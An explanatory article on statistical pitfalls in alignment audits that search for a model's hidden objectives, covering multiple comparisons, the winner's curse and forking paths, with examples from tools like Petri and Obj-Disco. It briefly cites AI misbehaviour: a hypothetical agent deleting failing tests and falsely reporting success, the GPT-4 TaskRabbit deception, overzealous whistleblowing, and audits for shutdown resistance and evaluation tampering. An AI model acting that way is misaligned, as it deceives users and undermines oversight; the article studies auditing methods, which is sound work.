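# Forking paths and multiple comparisons in the search for a model's hidden objectives

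## What an auditor searches for, and why searching weakens evidence

An alignment audit is a systematic search, by people or by AI systems working for them, for tendencies in an AI model that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. Some audits look for a hidden objective, which is a goal the model pursues without disclosing it, as distinct from a single bad output. Models don't come with a list of their goals, so auditors guess at many possible objectives, try many prompts, sort the results in several ways and report whatever stands out. This creates what statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons: anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a few that look striking by chance. A related problem, called forking paths, arises when the auditor would have analysed the data differently had the data looked different. Both problems affect how strongly a reported finding supports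 the claim that a model has a hidden objective.

### The steps of an audit

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of the work of auditing a model (the target model). Petri's design shows the usual steps. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are a few sentences describing a scenario or a suspicion. An investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to audit a target on its own, turns each seed into a plan. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools for the target to use, makes up the results those tools return and holds a conversation over many turns. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different branch. A judge, another language model, then scores each transcript for behaviours such as deception or sycophancy, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores. Anthropic's first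 trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

Suppose someone suspects an assistant of favouring its developer's products. "Favours its developer's products" is a candidate objective, a proposed description of a hidden objective that an audit can test. The auditor asks the assistant many times to recommend products such as a browser, a phone or an AI assistant, and a judge marks each reply that favours the developer. Because other models would also recommend a popular product, the count means little without a baseline, such as the answers other developers' models give to the same questions.

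Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, ran something close to this audit for a different purpose. Parikh asked 102 models for brands in 42 categories, putting each question that called for a single name to each model eight times. When asked which AI assistant to recommend, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15% of theirs. This appears to support the candidate objective, but the models did not favour their developers' other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. The cause of the 92% is therefore narrower than the objective the auditor had in mind.

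### Instance, pattern and objective

An auditor can claim that a model did something in one transcript, such as sabotaging a task (an instance), that it does X more often in context Y (a pattern), or that it does X because it pursues Z (an objective). How widely the auditor searched matters very differently for each kind of claim.

Suppose an investigator agent holds ten thousand conversations, and in one of them the target deletes a set of failing tests and tells the user that every test passed. The 9,999 uneventful conversations don't weaken the evidence that this happened, though they do matter for estimating how often it happens. Anthropic likewise regards individual cases of bad behaviour in Petri's output as informative, whatever the summary scores.

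The instance does have to be real, and a long search can turn up false ones. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a hundred, ten thousand harmless transcripts will yield about a hundred flags. Reading the flagged transcripts removes the problem but takes human hours. The reader also has to check how each transcript came about. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by the UK AI Security Institute of research on scheming in AI models, re-examines the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get a CAPTCHA solved. Something did happen, but less than the usual retelling implies, since a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and a researcher did the browsing, which the model could not do.

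Claims about patterns are more fragile than claims about single instances. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. Video can verify that one bad call, but whether the player cheats or merely misjudged the ball depends on what happens over many points, and showing only the worst call from a whole season doesn't settle it. The word "sabotage" carries the same risk, because a transcript that shows the model deleted the tests may not show that it meant to cheat the user. The paper's main historical example is the attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words. But they had an enormous volume of signing to choose from and no estimate of how often an apt pair of signs would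 turn up by chance.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, also distinguish failure cases from failure modes in audits of generative models. They argue that a collection of failure cases does not establish a failure mode.

A real pattern is not enough to establish an objective, because several objectives can produce the same pattern. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) shows how easily an auditor could go wrong with the running example. The experimenters gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them match each word to one of two names. On the public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" on 98% of the items. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figure was 53%, where chance is 50%. The difference was probably due to a line in the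 website's standing instructions telling the model that it was ChatGPT. When the experimenters added such a line, the preference came back. When they told GPT-4o that it was a rival model, the preference reversed. Its preference between companies reversed too, with GPT-4o favouring OpenAI over Google on 98% of items under its own name and on 10% under the rival's. An auditor who had tested only the website would have found a real pattern but inferred the wrong objective from it. The favouritism followed whatever identity the model had just been given, which loyalty to its actual developer does not predict.

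Petri's first trial produced a similar case, in which several models acting as agents inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Models sometimes also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting clean water into the ocean or sugar into candy, which a drive to prevent harm would not explain. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar story pattern.

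### From one test to many

To say how surprising a pattern is, an auditor needs to state what the data would look like without it. This statement is the null hypothesis that the candidate describes no real pattern in the target. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the target recommends its developer's products no more often than the baseline models do. Summerfield and colleagues point out that perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, because models answer with some randomness and will sometimes behave imperfectly without any goal behind it.

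The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose baseline models recommend the developer's browser 15% of the time, and the auditor asks the target 20 times. Under the null hypothesis that the target behaves like the baselines, it should recommend the browser about three times. If it does so seven times, the binomial formula gives a p-value of 0.022, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05. Six recommendations would give 0.067, which is above the threshold.

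The calculation that gives 0.022 assumes the null hypothesis that the target is innocent, so 0.022 cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading among the standard mistakes. More importantly for audits, the paper also warns that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including the assumption that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A search for hidden objectives breaks that assumption almost by definition.

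How badly it breaks depends on the number of tries. A single test at the 0.05 level, with the null hypothesis true, avoids a false finding with probability 0.95. If an auditor tests *m* candidates, all of them false, and the tests are independent, then the probability that every test avoids a false finding is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. So

P(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95^*m*.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) works this out for genetic studies, and the same numbers apply to an audit.

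| False candidates tested (*m*) | Chance of at least one false finding | Average number of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 10 |

Suppose the developer in the browser example sells 20 products, the target has no preference for any of them, and the auditor asks 20 times about each against the same 15% baseline. The chance that some product reaches seven recommendations is 1 − 0.978^20, or about 36%. (This is lower than the table's 64% because recommendations come in whole numbers, so the rule "seven or more" is stricter than 0.05.) The browser transcripts are the same whether the auditor tested one product or 20. A reader who sees only the winning product sees a result that should happen by luck one time in 45, but the audit as a whole would produce a result like it more than one time in three.

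Real candidates overlap. If the auditor tests "favours its developer's browser" and "favours its developer's software" on the same replies, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of a false finding is then usually lower than the formula gives. Twenty rewordings of one candidate amount to little more than one test. Strong evidence also remains convincing even after a long search. If the target had recommended the browser 18 times out of 20, the probability of that result under the null hypothesis would be about two in ten trillion, which would still be convincing after 200 tries or even a million. Similarly, the gap Parikh found between 92% and 15% is too large to come from a lucky search through 42 categories. Searching is a problem when effects are modest, and a subtle hidden objective may well produce a modest effect.

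### Why *m* is hard to know

An auditor often cannot supply the number the formula requires, partly for a conceptual reason. Statisticians call the set of tests over which an error rate is controlled a family, and they disagree about what belongs in it. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* notes that even for a standard analysis of two factors, some statisticians put the separate effects and their interaction in one family and others in several. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, collect advice running from "abandon adjustment" to "always adjust", and propose a rule based on how results are reported instead of on the study design. If some results get more emphasis *because* their p-values were small, then all the tests that were candidates for that emphasis form a family. An auditor who tests 20 products and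 headlines the browser result because of its small p-value has a family of 20. If the auditor instead reports all 20 results with equal weight, and draws no conclusion from the browser in particular, the rule requires no adjustment.

The rule also rules out a common excuse, that each test asked a separate question. In the example given with the rule, a drug company tests three doses, finds that only the third works, and makes this excuse. By recommending the third dose, the company has singled it out for its result, so it must account for all three. Likewise, an auditor who says "we never claimed a general bias, only a bias about browsers" must account for the whole search if that is how the browser bias was found. This seems the right rule for audits, since almost any published finding about a hidden objective was published because it stood out.

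The rest of the reason is practical, since much of the search goes uncounted. An investigator agent tries a line of questioning, sees nothing interesting, rolls the conversation back and tries another, and no one lists the abandoned branch as a test. The judge scores several behaviours per transcript, and 14 models allow 91 pairwise comparisons on each behaviour. Teams also run many agents at once. Researchers at Anthropic found that a single investigator agent tended to fixate on its early ideas and solved an auditing game, a test in which one team plants an objective for another to find, in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The improvement is a good reason to search widely, but a wider search also multiplies the tries behind the pooled findings. The auditor can't fix *m* at the start either. As Madras and colleagues observe,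 an agent can get through many hypotheses quickly when the target has clear tendencies but uses up its budget on a few when the target is noisy, and nobody knows in advance which sort of target it is. Forking paths add tests that no one ran but would have run on different outputs. The usual corrections for multiple testing require a known family of tests.

An auditor can get evidence without reconstructing the whole search by separating exploration from confirmation. In exploration, the auditor may try anything, and the result is a candidate hypothesis. *MultipleTesting.com*, a guide for life scientists, describes such analyses as fit to generate hypotheses but not to prove them. In confirmation, the auditor takes a few candidates, fixed beforehand, and tests them on held-out data, meaning prompts and outputs that weren't used to propose or choose them.

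Madras and colleagues measured what happens to an AI auditor's findings at that second stage. They had language models search text and image models for patterns, such as the circumstances in which an image model draws mostly right-handed people. The search methods were published or obvious ones, and none included a statistical test. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. Averaged over all tasks, the estimated share of false findings ranged from about 40% to about 95%, depending on the method. When the investigator agent searched for replies without hedging words, it reported an average of 7.5 patterns, of which 6.2 passed the check. On handedness it again reported 7.5, but only 2.9 passed. A check with 100 queries can miss a small but real pattern, so some of the patterns that failed may be real. The experiment also doesn't separate failures caused by selecting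 the strongest results from a long list from those caused by reading too much into a few examples, though fresh queries expose both.

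## Reporting the best-scoring of many candidate objectives

An auditor who scores many candidate objectives will usually report the one with the highest score. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even when all of them are pure noise, so the auditor can't interpret it as if they had scored only one candidate.

Suppose an auditor has 200 candidates and all of them are false. Each names a behaviour and a condition that should bring it out, such as recommending the developer's browser when the user mentions work. For each candidate the auditor runs 100 prompts with the condition and 100 without it (the two arms of the test), and the behaviour turns up in 10% of replies either way. The true rise is zero, but the measured rise varies by luck, with a standard error of

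√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. A single candidate would show a rise of 8 points or more about one time in 26. But the largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate should show a rise of nearly 12 points. Luck usually pushes the two arms in opposite directions, so the auditor might report that the behaviour went from 4% of replies to 16%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would demand a rise of about 15 points here.

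| False candidates | Expected best rise, 100 prompts per arm | Expected best rise, 400 prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 16.3 | 8.2 |

The expected best grows slowly with the number of candidates *m* and never exceeds √(2 ln *m*) standard errors. Increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 10,000 adds less than 5 points, while quadrupling the number of prompts halves every value in the column.

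Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. Suppose one true candidate is tested alongside 199 false ones, and its condition raises the behaviour from 10% to 18%. With 100 prompts per arm, the true candidate ranks first only about a quarter of the time. When it does, its measured rise averages about 14 points instead of 8, because it needs a lucky sample to outscore every false candidate. If the auditor requires a measured rise of at least 15 points, the true candidate passes in about 9% of audits, and each of those audits overstates its effect by at least 7 points.

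This overestimate is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, illustrate it with JOBSTART, a job-training programme for high-school dropouts tested at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Only the San Jose site showed a large gain, of more than $6,500 in earnings over two years. When the Department of Labor had 12 other sites copy San Jose, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median error of nearly $2,000. The ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

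### Candidates that overlap

The figure of 12 points assumes 200 independent candidates, but real candidates overlap. If the 200 were 20 ideas, each in ten wordings that always received identical scores, there would be only 20 independent scores, and the expected best would fall to 7.9 points.

Geneticists face the same overlap because people tend to inherit neighbouring DNA variants together, so they estimate an effective number of independent tests. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*, for example, reduced 7,519,176 variants to 431,896 effective tests before setting its significance threshold.

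These estimates can go badly wrong. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out several formulas, all based on the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which measure how far the scores move together. One formula is

effective number = 1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/*m*).

One formula for the effective number of independent tests gives 191 for 20 ideas, each in ten identical wordings, when the right answer is 20. Another formula gives 20. It counts 1 for every eigenvalue of at least 1, then adds the fractional part of each eigenvalue. An auditor can avoid choosing a formula by shuffling the condition labels many times and recording the best score each time.

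Overlap lowers the risk of a false alarm, but it also makes the winner's exact wording less trustworthy. Suppose the true objective is "favours its developer's products", a near-paraphrase is "favours its developer's software", and their scores on the same replies have a correlation of 0.9. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 4.2 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 1.9 points. If the true description fits better by 1 point, the paraphrase will still score higher in about three audits out of ten. More prompts help, but as Andrews and colleagues point out, some near-ties are too close to resolve at any sample size.

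Language model leaderboards have the same problem, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes publishing how often each model would occupy each rank and grouping models into tiers. An auditor could similarly report a top tier of candidate objectives instead of a single winner.

### Obj-Disco

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a system that searches for objectives by repeatedly keeping the best candidate. Obj-Disco analyses a model that developers have trained on a reward signal, a score for each reply that often comes from a separate reward model. The scores alone don't show which behaviours they encourage, so Obj-Disco tries to rewrite the reward as a weighted sum of a few plain descriptions, such as "increase response length and verbosity". It needs the reward scores and copies of the model saved during training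 (checkpoints), which outside auditors rarely have. Its results describe what training encouraged, which may differ from what the finished model pursues.

In each round the system draws 100 prompts at random and keeps the 25 with the largest residuals, where the descriptions found so far predict the reward worst. It shows these prompts, three at a time, to a proposer model, GPT-4o-mini, along with how the replies changed over training. The proposer suggests two objectives for each batch, for up to 18 candidates a round. A judge scores replies against each candidate. The system then fits the weights on the earlier checkpoints and picks the candidate that leaves the smallest prediction error on the last one. This is a greedy search, since the system picks the best available addition each round and never revisits that choice. The chosen candidate joins the list if it passes two checks.

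The first check is whether a person applying the description would give roughly the same scores as the judge. Chen and colleagues use two models in place of people, average their scores on 50 samples, and accept an average gap of up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, is also the judge, so the gap is roughly half what it would be with the other model alone. When they later compared model scores with human raters' scores, the correlation was 0.497. The second check is whether the average score follows a smooth curve over training. It allows a mean squared error of up to 0.12, so predictions that typically miss by a third of the scale can pass.

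Neither check accounts for the number of candidates tried. To do that, Chen and colleagues would need to know how much the best of 18 candidates would reduce the error if none of them described anything in the reward. The last checkpoint can't show this. It wasn't used to fit the weights, but the system used it to pick the winner, so it isn't held-out data for that winner. Chen and colleagues found that two candidates per batch worked better than one, and they credit the larger search space. That is a fair reason to search more widely, but a wider search also makes it more likely that a candidate will score well by chance. They did apply a Bonferroni correction to comparisons between methods in a study with human raters.

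The best evidence that the discovered objectives fit by more than chance comes from training new models. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the discovered objectives and measured the original reward it earned as a fraction of what a model trained directly on that reward earned. The ratio consistently exceeded 90%, both for rewards they had built from three known objectives and for open-source reward models. Descriptions that fitted only by chance would be unlikely to produce such a high ratio, because the new model writes new replies. But the test covers the set as a whole, so one useless description among three might barely affect the result. The ratio also counts reward that the untrained model would have earned anyway, so a ratio of 90% doesn't mean that the discovered objectives reproduced 90% of the change from training. When Chen and colleagues asked for five objectives from a reward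 built from three, the first three closely matched the real ones and the last two were narrower, related objectives.

Their case study comes closest to an audit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, then ran the search 34 times. In 20 of the runs (58.8%), a judge flagged at least one misaligned objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Asking a language model for the objectives without the rounds of search produced no misaligned objectives in 34 runs. When the system could choose only from 15 objectives proposed in advance, the number of runs with a misaligned objective was 15, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Drawing prompts at random instead of by residual gave 11 such runs (p = 0.051).

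The 58.8% rate measures how often the search flags something, and a search prone to false alarms could score just as high, so the rate alone can't show that the flags are right. Chen and colleagues did read samples from the final model to confirm the behaviours. They also took one discovered set, replaced the misaligned objective with a corrective one, retrained the model and searched ten more times. None of the ten runs produced a misaligned objective. If the search flagged 58.8% of models regardless of what was in them, the probability of ten clean runs in a row would be about 1 in 7,000, which is good evidence that the flags depend on the model. But ten clean runs are still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, and this model is an easy control because the retraining had actively discouraged harmful advice.

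The runs also produced different descriptions of the incentive. Chen and colleagues print four of them: growing permissiveness about illegal acts; *less* endorsement of illegal activities, along with more prejudiced language; more disclosure of sensitive personal details; and nothing clearly misaligned. An auditor who ran the search once would have reported whichever of these came up.

### Testing the winner again

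The simplest remedy is to fix the top-scoring candidate's wording, its condition and the judge, and then test that candidate on held-out prompts. The held-out estimate has no winner's curse because it wasn't selected for being high. With 200 false candidates, the top scorer's rise would fall on average from 12 points to zero. It would pass a 0.05 test on the held-out prompts about 5% of the time, however many candidates were tried.

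When the data are fixed, this can lead to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, using half the data to choose a site and half to estimate its effect lowered the average benefit by 26%. An auditor can usually generate more replies instead of splitting the data. A bigger worry is that the true candidate may never reach the second test, since the 8-point candidate above came first in only a quarter of audits. Taking the top 20 forward would include it about 70% of the time, but correcting for 20 tests would raise the number of new prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point rise from about 230 per arm to about 500. That seems worthwhile when generating replies takes little time or money. However, the new prompts are only a fresh test for one round. If the winner fails and the auditor rewords it and tries again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the search.

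Another approach shrinks the winner's score instead of measuring it again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this to systems that repeatedly generate variants of themselves and keep the best-scoring one. The method subtracts the variance expected from noise alone from the variance of the measured scores and treats the remainder, *s*², as real variation. It then multiplies the winner's lead over the average by *s*²/(*s*² + noise variance). With 200 false candidates, *s*² is close to zero, so the method correctly removes nearly all of the lead.

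Shrinkage works well when many candidates differ a little, but an audit may contain one large effect among many zeros. Suppose 199 candidates are false and one has a true rise of 20 points. The true effects then have a variance of about 2, compared with a noise variance of 18, so shrinkage multiplies the lead by 0.1 and reduces the real 20-point rise to 2 points. Andrews and colleagues warn of a related problem with methods that assume normally distributed effects. In simulations based on data about American neighbourhoods, such a method's 95% intervals contained the truth between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

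### Intervals that allow for having won

Sometimes an auditor can't collect new replies, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model. Andrews and colleagues show how to correct the original estimate instead. Since the candidate won, its score must have exceeded the runner-up's. Its score therefore doesn't follow a full normal curve around the true effect μ, but only the part of that curve above the runner-up's score *r*. If the winner scored *x*, the corrected estimate is the value of μ that satisfies

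P(X > *x* | X > *r*; μ) = 1/2.

This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and then 0.975 gives the two ends of a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the candidates are independent and the winner rose 12 points, with a standard error of 4.2. If the runner-up rose 5 points, the corrected estimate is 11.7 and the interval runs from about 1 to 20, compared with 4 to 20 without the correction. If the runner-up rose 11 points, the corrected estimate drops to 0.3 and the interval runs from about −55 to +19. That interval is useless, since a behaviour that starts at 10% can't fall by 55 points.

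For independent candidates, *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the test to checking whether the smallest p-value is below α times the second smallest, where α is the chosen threshold. Suppose α is 0.05 and the best score is 12, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0023. If the second-best score is 11, with a p-value of 0.0048, the best score fails because its p-value is above the cutoff of 0.00024. If the second-best score is 5, with a p-value of 0.12, the cutoff rises to 0.006 and the best score passes.

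Paraphrases usually inflate the winning score less than independent rivals do, because beating a near-copy takes little luck. With scores of 12 and 11 and a correlation of 0.9, the general formula lowers the cut-off from 11 to 2, so the correction hardly changes the estimate. An almost exact tie still produces a very wide interval.

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first builds a wide interval that would hold for every candidate at once, then applies the correction on the assumption that the true effect lies inside that interval. The final interval is never longer than the first, which extends about 18 points either side of the winner's score in the example with 200 candidates. The auditor loses the guarantee for the particular candidate that won and gets one that holds on average over the candidates that might have won. Hybrid intervals can be much shorter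 than fully conditional ones. In the neighbourhood data, they averaged 3.58 percentile points in width, compared with 21.46 for the fully conditional intervals and 1.13 for the ordinary ones.

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), Bakshi, Gao and colleagues get shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the choice of winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects to randomising because it also means choosing worse candidates. This may be a reasonable trade-off for an audit, because the top few candidates are often hard to tell apart.

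For JOBSTART, the conditional and hybrid corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. Luck in selection therefore doesn't explain why the copies failed. Andrews and colleagues point to features such as the programme's close links with local employers. An audit finding can similarly fail on new prompts if the pattern was real but depended on something in the original prompts.

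All these corrections require the scores of the losing candidates, which an investigator agent that abandons weak lines of questioning may not have kept. Testing the winning candidate on new prompts doesn't require those scores, so auditors should prefer this test whenever they still have access to the model.

### When several objectives fit equally well

A candidate can pass every test on new prompts and still be the wrong objective. If objectives A and B predict the same replies to every prompt the auditor uses, no amount of data from those prompts will separate them. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

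P(A | data)/P(B | data) = [P(data | A)/P(data | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)].

When A and B make identical predictions, the bracket with the data equals 1, so the data don't change the auditor's preference between them. Statisticians call such objectives non-identifiable. Testing on new prompts will tend to rule out a candidate that won by chance, but it can't distinguish a wrong candidate from the right one if both make the same predictions.

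Researchers have studied non-identifiability, where different objectives fit the same behaviour, mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies three sources of the problem. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change behaviour. Two substantively different rewards can also both make the observed behaviour optimal, which matters most to an auditor. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports non-identifiability as a weakness when researchers apply the technique to language models.

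One response is to report a range of objectives instead of only the best-scoring one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent a language model's objective as a set of weights on features of its text. They compare replies from a model trained to be less toxic with replies from the original model, and calculate a probability distribution over the weights. The distribution narrows as they add comparisons, and they treat a steady fall in its overall volume as evidence that the objective is becoming less ambiguous.

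Reporting a range of objectives is more honest than reporting a single answer, but the range's overall volume is a poor guide to whether the data resolve any particular ambiguity. The volume shrinks even if the data narrow the range in some directions and leave it as wide as before in another, and the two objectives the auditor cares about may differ only in that other direction. The range also covers only objectives the chosen features can express.

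*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely when ambiguity about a reward is harmless. Let *f* be what the data reveal about a reward, and *g* what someone wants to work out from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same *f* also have the same *g*. In an audit, *f* is the model's behaviour on the auditor's prompts, and *g* might be its behaviour after release. If two objectives agree on every audit prompt and in every situation that users will create, the auditor doesn't need to choose between them. But auditors who look for hidden objectives usually fear that a model will behave well under test and differently elsewhere.

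Skalse and colleagues note that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity, and an auditor can choose tasks for which the remaining candidate objectives predict different behaviour. For example, more replies from GPT-4o's public website could not have distinguished the model's loyalty to its developer from loyalty to its assigned identity, but telling the model that it was a rival model did.

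## Analysis choices made after seeing the outputs

The corrections for a best-scoring candidate start from a list of the candidates the auditor scored. An auditor who scores one candidate and runs one test has no such list, but can still have a multiple comparisons problem. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem arises whenever a researcher would have run a different test if the data had come out differently.

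A test *T*(*y*; φ) depends on the data *y* and on φ, which stands for all the choices that go into the analysis (what to measure, what to exclude, which groups to compare). A researcher can fix φ beforehand and compute *T*(*y*; φ), or go fishing by computing *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think that many researchers instead compute a single *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the choices are a function of the data.

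One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. When critics complained of multiple comparisons, Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one hypothesis, taken from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that the hypothesis could be tested in several ways. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a difference in just one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days and truthfully said that they were following the literature.

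It can be fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on data that were never observed. Calculating it requires knowing how the researchers would have analysed those data.

Choosing a test after seeing the outputs can double an auditor's false-positive rate, even if the auditor runs only one test. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours its developer's products, and asks it equal numbers of questions about software and hardware. The model has no preference. The auditor looks at the counts of favourable replies before choosing a test. If both counts are high, the auditor pools the replies and tests whether the model favours the developer's products in general. If only one is high, the auditor tests for a preference for the developer's software or hardware alone. The auditor then runs one one-sided test at the 0.05 level, on whichever result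 is furthest above the baseline. The chance of a false finding is about 11%, the same as if the auditor had run all three tests and reported the best, but an auditor who had run all three would know how many tests to correct for.

An auditor could object that a report should follow the evidence, so if the transcripts had pointed to hardware, the report would rightly have been about hardware. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this, but they say that anyone who argues this way has to give up the p-value. They also accept that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is a small problem when effects are large and measurements are precise.

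Avoiding p-values doesn't help. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (Pu and Kay) describes a study in which people explored synthetic datasets and wrote down what they noticed, without running any tests. About 74% of their insights were false. An auditor who forms an impression from reading transcripts faces much the same risk.

### From 5% to 61%

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much ordinary analysis choices, combined, raise the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments for each scenario, with 20 people per group and no real effect, and counted how often at least one available analysis gave p < 0.05.

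Choosing between two correlated outcomes, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Collecting ten more people per group if the first test failed raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and running three conditions and choosing which to report raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who did all four would get a false positive 60.7% of the time, or 21.5% of the time at a stricter threshold of 0.01.

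The combined rate is so high because the choices multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of handling the conditions make 72 combinations. These overlap heavily because they use mostly the same data, so the 61% rate is about what 18 independent tests would give. That rate applies to someone who would accept a significant result from any of the combinations. With only the choice of outcome and the option of adding participants, the rate was 14.4%.

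To show that this can happen with real data, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger, as measured by date of birth (p = 0.040).

### Forks in a model audit

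An audit offers at least as many choices as a psychology experiment. The auditor picks the seed instructions, the judge and its rubric (the written scoring instructions), the score at which a transcript counts as a violation, the baseline model, the transcripts to exclude and the wording of the candidate. There is usually a respectable reason to revise any of these after seeing some outputs, such as a seed that produced stilted conversations or a judge that classified a joke as a threat. But auditors are more likely to look for such reasons when the results disappoint them.

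Changing only the judge's rubric can shift a result substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions and had one judge model apply each to six target models' answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Changing the instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points, and superficial rewording that kept the structure and framing fixed shifted it by up to 20.1 points. Both shifts are larger than the 12-point rise that the best of 200 false candidates would show by luck with 100 prompts per arm.

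Rerunning an unchanged judge is also a fork. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with its randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Outcomes changed on 43% of prompts where the judge had scored the two answers as equal, compared with about 5% where it had strongly preferred one. If audit judges behave similarly, the overall share of transcripts an audit flags could be fairly stable, while the borderline transcripts it flags could depend on which run the auditor kept.

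The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in enough detail to count the analysis choices. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, used Inspect Petri to look for four behaviours: resisting shutdown, continuing to run without authorisation, tampering with evaluations and weakening oversight. It wrote 16 scenarios and ran each 20 times, for 320 audits per model. A single frontier model played the investigator and graded each transcript from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Reflection dropped four kinds of audit and reported the share of the rest graded 7 or higher.

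The table gives each of seven choices one alternative that an auditor might defend.

| Choice | Reflection's protocol | Alternative | Analyses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model seems aware of being tested | Drop the audit | Keep it | 2 |
| Judge calls the setup invalid | Drop the audit | Drop it only if a person agrees | 4 |
| Model never reaches the decision point | Drop the audit | Count it as no violation | 8 |
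| Transcript lacks evidence of what happened | Drop the audit | Count it as no violation | 16 |
| Cut-off | 7 or higher | 5 or higher | 32 |
| Judge | Same model as the investigator | A different model | 64 |
| Baseline | Several other models | The most similar model | 128 |

Any of the four behaviours could be the headline, so the 320 transcripts allow 512 different results. Changing the seeds or the 60-turn limit on conversations would add more, but would need new transcripts. Nothing suggests that Reflection varied any of these choices after seeing the grades. But even a single analysis can be biased if its choices were made after seeing the grades, so a reader would still want to know when Reflection settled each one.

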